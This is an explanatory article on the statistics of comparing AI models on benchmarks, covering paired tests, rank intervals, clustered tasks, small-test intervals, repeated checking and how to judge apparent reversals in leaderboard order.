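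Each score should also come with its setup, effort level and any limits on cost or computing. ARC Prize's combined table puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard setup in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapted one. Comparing the two would suggest a gain of 92 points in two months, but the gain in the standard setup alone was 55 points. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions only the 99.9%, although ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

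## How to report a lead and judge a reversal

A claim that one model leads another is about some set of tasks, and the lead's margin of error depends on which set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary by the US standards agency NIST of its own report, distinguishes the two main choices. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions of that kind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

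The usual standard error is appropriate for generalized accuracy, but NIST found that it is too large for benchmark accuracy. A company that claims only a record on one fixed benchmark can therefore support that claim with a smaller lead.

### What counts as one observation

The population also decides what a tester should count as one observation, or unit. The paired test that Neuhof and Benjamini ran on MMLU divides a lead by its standard error:

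t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gap across units ÷ √number of units)

The average gap is the same for every choice of unit, but the standard deviation and the number of units are not. These invented figures for a one-point lead use the study's real numbers of units:

| Unit | Number of units | Standard deviation (points) | Standard error (points) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | 50 | 0.07 | 15 |
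| One prompt wording | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| One subject | 57 | 5 | 0.66 | 1.5 |

A lead needs a t of about 2 to be significant at the 95% level. This lead's t is well above 2 when the units are answers but below 2 when they are subjects, the relevant unit for a claim about knowledge in general. The 15 models in the study, such as Llama 3 70B, are too old to show which model leads now, but the calculation works the same way for current models.

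On 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly have ranked in the top three, so those subjects give almost no information about the order. Neuhof and Benjamini also ranked the models on the other 30 subjects alone. Choosing subjects and ranking models with the same data can produce false leads, so they assigned 30% of the 5% error allowance to choosing subjects and the other 70% to ranking models.

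Tasks that share a source cause the same problem. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a math test with many versions of each problem, made from a template. The standard deviation of a small Qwen model's score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

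The textbook formula for this effect is

increase in the standard error = √(1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

where V is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. Ten problems per template then multiply the standard error by 2.8, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. The measured increase was larger, about 3.5 times, because the draws from 100 different templates used up much of the supply and so varied less than the formula assumes.

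On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project are much less alike, with a median ρ of 0.034. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Adjusting for task difficulty lowered the median ρ to 0.012. These correlations apply to one model's score, and the effect on a gap between two models is probably smaller because difficulty that both models share cancels out.

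### From paired tests to a range of ranks

With more than two models, the paired tests can be combined into a rank interval for each one. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, give this procedure for a 95% interval:

1. Choose the unit, and calculate the model's gap to every rival on each unit.
2. For each rival, run one paired test of whether the rival is better and another of whether the model is better.
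3. Apply Holm's correction to all the tests in the first direction, with a 2.5% error allowance, and then do the same in the second direction.
4. Count the significant results:

best rank = 1 + number of rivals significantly better than the model

worst rank = number of models − number of rivals significantly worse than the model

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable if the two models were equally good. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false result among several tests. It starts with the smallest p-value, which must be no larger than the error allowance divided by the number of tests. It then compares the next smallest with the allowance divided by one less than the number of tests, and continues this way until a p-value is too large.

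Suppose A has the highest score among five models:

| Rival | p-value for "A is better" | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.01% | 0.63% | A is better |
| D | 0.40% | 0.83% | A is better |
| C | 1.00% | 1.25% | A is better |
| B | 20% | 2.50% | Undecided |

No rival is significantly better than A, and three are significantly worse, so A's rank interval is 1 to 2. The simpler Bonferroni correction applies the strictest limit, 0.63%, to every test. It would leave the comparison with C undecided and make the interval 1 to 3.

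The procedure also works for human votes, with Bradley-Terry scores and their covariances in place of the paired gaps. Neuhof and Benjamini applied it to 45 models in a public Arena dataset. Their intervals matched Arena's own rank spread for about half the models and were wider for most of the others. GPT-4.1's range, for instance, widened from 10–19 to 9–20. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place under both methods.

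A bootstrap can produce rank intervals too, but the ordinary version fails when models are tied. If three models are tied for first, each could equally well be placed first, second or third, so a correct interval has to include all three positions. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated leaderboards with known true scores and made some of the models exactly equal. They set targets of 90% to 98% for the share of true ranks inside the intervals:

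| Method | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 66% | 98% |
| Paired tests with Holm's correction | 98% | 99.9% |

The bootstrap treats the chance order of tied models as real, which is also why it underestimates the winner's curse. Its intervals are therefore least reliable for closely matched leaders, where readers need them most. The test-based intervals err in the other direction and are somewhat wider than necessary.

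### One model's rank or all the ranks

The 95% guarantee of such a rank interval applies only if the reader chose the model before seeing the results. A reader who picks out whichever model came first needs simultaneous intervals, which are wider because they all have to be correct at once. Neuhof and Benjamini compute these by testing every pair of models in both directions and applying Holm's correction to all the tests together, which makes 210 tests for 15 models.

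The difference is large. In the earlier 500-question example, the gap between two models had a paired standard error of 1.4 points. If all pairs among 15 models were like that, separating one pair would take these leads:

| Claim | Lead needed (standard errors) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A beats one rival chosen in advance | 1.96 | 2.8 |
| A's rank, with A chosen in advance | 1.96 to 2.91 | 2.8 to 4.1 |
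| All 15 ranks at once | 3.31 to 3.49 | 4.7 to 4.9 |

The lower figures apply when the procedure has already separated all the other pairs. So a three-point lead could be good evidence that one model is better in a planned comparison of two, but weak evidence that a model belongs at the top of a leaderboard.

### Average rank and rank on a new task

Someone choosing a model for a new kind of work needs a different interval, because a model that is almost certainly first on average can still come fifth on the next task. Neuhof and Benjamini call the range of ranks for a new task a prediction interval. To compute it, they calculate the model's rank interval on each existing task, sort the best ranks and the worst ranks separately, and drop a share of the most extreme values at each end.

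The MMLU analysis took each model's ranks on 47 subjects, dropped about a quarter of them at each end, and kept the other ten subjects for checking. The resulting range should contain the model's rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time, and it met that target for every model in the check. This guarantee is weak, but a stronger one would have required wider ranges.

More data doesn't necessarily narrow the prediction intervals. Extra questions make each task's ranks more certain, but a model's performance still varies from task to task. In the simulations, increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 60 left the intervals almost as wide as before.

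The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has only nine tests. Even if they were a random sample of possible tests, a range covering all of a model's plausible ranks on the nine would be guaranteed only a 75% chance of containing its rank on a tenth. That range could be wide for a leading model, since six models each led at least one of the nine tests in October 2026.

### The smallest difference worth caring about

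A statistically significant lead may still be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini found that 570,000 MMLU answers were enough to give every model its own rank. But when they required a lead of more than two points, the models' rank intervals overlapped for every choice of unit, even with all of those answers.

The margin has to come from outside the results, for example from the improvement that would justify the cost of switching models. Anyone who wants to derive it from scores should use separate data. With a margin of two points, the interval around A's lead could support any of these conclusions:

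| 95% interval for A's lead (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +2.4 to +5.0 | A leads by enough to matter |
| +0.5 to +3.5 | A leads, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| +0.3 to +1.5 | A leads by too little to matter |
| −1.2 to +0.9 | The models are practically equivalent |
| −0.8 to +4.8 | Undecided |

The last interval is from the 500-question example. It contains zero, like the one above it, but it also contains leads large enough to matter, so it can't support a claim that the models are equivalent.

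Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a whole leaderboard this way in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. They place one model above another only when the evidence supports a lead larger than the margin, and they list every other pair as "unresolved". Margins add up along a chain, so if A leads B by more than two points and B leads C by more than two, A leads C by more than four.

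### Tests with few tasks

Four of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index have fewer than 100 tasks. With so few tasks, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals did no better.

For a single score they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With p as the share of right answers, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

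(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For a model that solves 30 out of 30 tasks, the result is 89% to 100%.

The Bayesian version starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally plausible. After the test, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution:

true success rate ~ Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

For a score of 30 out of 30, the 95% credible interval is 89% to 99.9%. One can estimate the probability that model A is better than model B by drawing many values from each model's distribution and counting how often A's is higher. The same method works with the draws behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

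If A solves 28 of 30 tasks and B solves 25, the probability that A is better is about 87%. In the 500-question example, where A won 30 of the 50 disagreements, a similar calculation gives 92%. A two-point lead on a large paired test can therefore be stronger evidence than a ten-point lead on a small unpaired one. Bowyer and colleagues advise using the paired calculation for small tests too, when results for each question are available.

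Results from small tests are even harder to interpret when the tasks are related. One common remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole sources instead of single tasks. When Qiu tried this on 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, because two projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ. With a single project, the intervals never contained the true score. Qiu restored coverage to 94% or 95% by estimating ρ from other teams' published results and widening the ordinary interval to match.

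### Checking the ranking again and again

Most confidence intervals assume that the number of tasks is fixed in advance and the result is calculated once. But people check leaderboards while votes and scores are still arriving, and each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times during the test. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

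Their own method stays valid however often anyone looks. It keeps score with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on A at every task:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (A's score − B's score))

With λ = 0.25, the wealth grows by a quarter when only A solves the task and shrinks by a quarter when only B does. If A is no better than B, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. A tester can therefore stop and declare A better as soon as the wealth reaches 20 units.

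In the 500-question example, 30 wins and 20 losses would leave this gambler with 1.25³⁰ × 0.75²⁰, or about 2.6 units, far short of 20. Khosravi and Huo actually average over five stakes between 3% and 50%, which gives about 1.6 units here. Ranking several models at once requires more evidence. With six models, a Bonferroni correction would raise the target for each pair to 600 units, though their method can sometimes require less.

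The protection reduces statistical power only slightly if the tester ends up checking the results only once, halfway through or later. But it requires a fixed list of models, tasks in random order, and scores for all the models on the same tasks. A leaderboard that adds new models every week doesn't meet those conditions, and neither do Arena's votes.

The chance of a false claim to the lead also grows as more models are launched. Suppose 20 companies each launch a model exactly as good as the current leader, and each tests at the 95% confidence level whether its model is better. Each has a 2.5% chance of finding a statistically significant lead by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one company wrongly announces that it has overtaken the leader is about 40%.

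Another way to recheck a lead is to repeat the whole benchmark. Gao and colleagues ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs combined, and every reversal was among the same three closely matched models. Their method, which also allows repeated checks, settled 41 of the 45 model pairs after two runs. This result applies only to the questions in GSM8K.

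### Where the current advice comes from

Much of the present advice comes from Miller, and Qiu checks Miller's kind of planning calculation against real results. Miller also proposed reporting results in two standard tables. The first lists each score with its standard error, the number of questions and the number of groups the questions come from. The second lists the difference, standard error, confidence interval and correlation for each pair of models.

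He recommends calculating, before running a test, the smallest lead it could reliably detect. In his example, a test with 198 questions, each run once, can detect a lead of about 13 points 80% of the time. Running each question ten times reduces that to about 7 points. The 7-point figure corrects the same variance error that appears in his 1,000-question rule.

Miller also warns against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier scores. In one example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. With the randomness removed, the model always correctly answers the questions it had a better than even chance of getting right, and always misses the rest. The variance between questions triples, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

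Official guidance has begun to address these issues. The report that NIST summarized recommends that testers state which kind of accuracy they mean and disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates mixed models, which work much like item response theory. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for 22 frontier AI models but rely on more assumptions.

Mixed models can also show where extra runs would help. The tested AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the fallacy test, so repeated runs would improve precision more on that test.

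In January 2026, NIST released a broader draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment until 31 March. It includes a section on analyzing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. That document recommends checking whether a benchmark has enough questions, and recording every change to the test procedure and its effect on the results.

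The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that testers should always grade all models the same way, but may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. This matches the split between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. The network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no guidance on when a lead is large enough to announce.

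### What a report of a lead should contain

For the 500-question example, a complete report could fit in one table:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A is better than B on further questions of this kind |
| Paired difference | A leads by 2.0 points (74.0% against 72.0%) |
| 95% interval | −0.8 to +4.8 points |
| Units | 500 questions from separate sources, one run each |
| Test setup | Same software, tools, effort setting and limits for both models |
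| Models and variants tried | Two models chosen in advance, one variant of each |
| Smallest difference that matters | 2 points, fixed before the test |
| Probability of superiority | 92%, if all success rates were equally plausible beforehand |
| Conclusion | Undecided |

The probability and the interval are consistent. A 92% chance that A is better leaves an 8% chance that it isn't, which is too much for a 95% interval to exclude zero. The probability is useful to someone who has to choose a model today and would lose little by choosing wrongly. But it is easy to misread, because it counts leads of any size, including ones too small to matter.

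The number of models and variants is the hardest item for outsiders to reconstruct. If A were the best of ten private variants, the 92% would be too high, and readers could not tell from the rest of the table. A report on a composite index should also include the weights, the version, and whether other reasonable weights would change the leader.

### Judging a reversal

Suppose A leads B by 1.0 point in October, and B leads A by 1.2 points in November. Each lead has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the two tests are independent. The change in the gap then has a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7 points:

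| | A's lead over B (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | +1.0 | 1.2 | −1.4 to +3.4 |
| November | −1.2 | 1.2 | −3.6 to +1.2 |
| Change | 2.2 | 1.7 | −1.1 to +5.5 |

All three intervals contain zero, so the evidence doesn't establish that A was ahead in October, that B was ahead in November, or that anything changed in between. Two equally good models would swap places between two independent tests half the time.

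If neither model changed and both tests measured the same thing, the best estimate is the average of the two results, which puts B ahead by 0.1 points. The interval runs from a 1.8-point lead for B to a 1.6-point lead for A. The sensible headline in November would be that the models are close and that two tests have not shown which is better.

To establish a reversal, A must have a significant lead in the first test and B must have one in the second. A significant change in the lead isn't enough. If A's lead had gone from +2.0 to −1.8 points, the 3.8-point change would be significant, but neither lead would be, since each would need to reach about 2.4 points. A might have been clearly ahead in October and level with B in November.

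Taken separately, the two results give an 80% chance that A was ahead in October and an 84% chance that B was ahead in November. Multiplying these to get a 67% chance of a true reversal is valid only if the true gaps in the two months were independent. If the models and the test stayed the same, so did the true gap, and the chance of a true reversal is zero.

More often, B's developer releases a new version, and both comparisons use A's October score. Luck in that score affects both gaps equally, so it cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. The change in the gap is then the new version's gain over the old one. If the three scores have equal and independent errors, that gain of 2.2 points has a standard error of 1.2 instead of 1.7. The interval, −0.2 to +4.6, still just includes zero.

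These calculations require the same test on both dates. If the index version or test setup changes between the two results, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the Intelligence Index, the order can change even though both models stayed the same. Retesting both models under the same conditions rules out that explanation.
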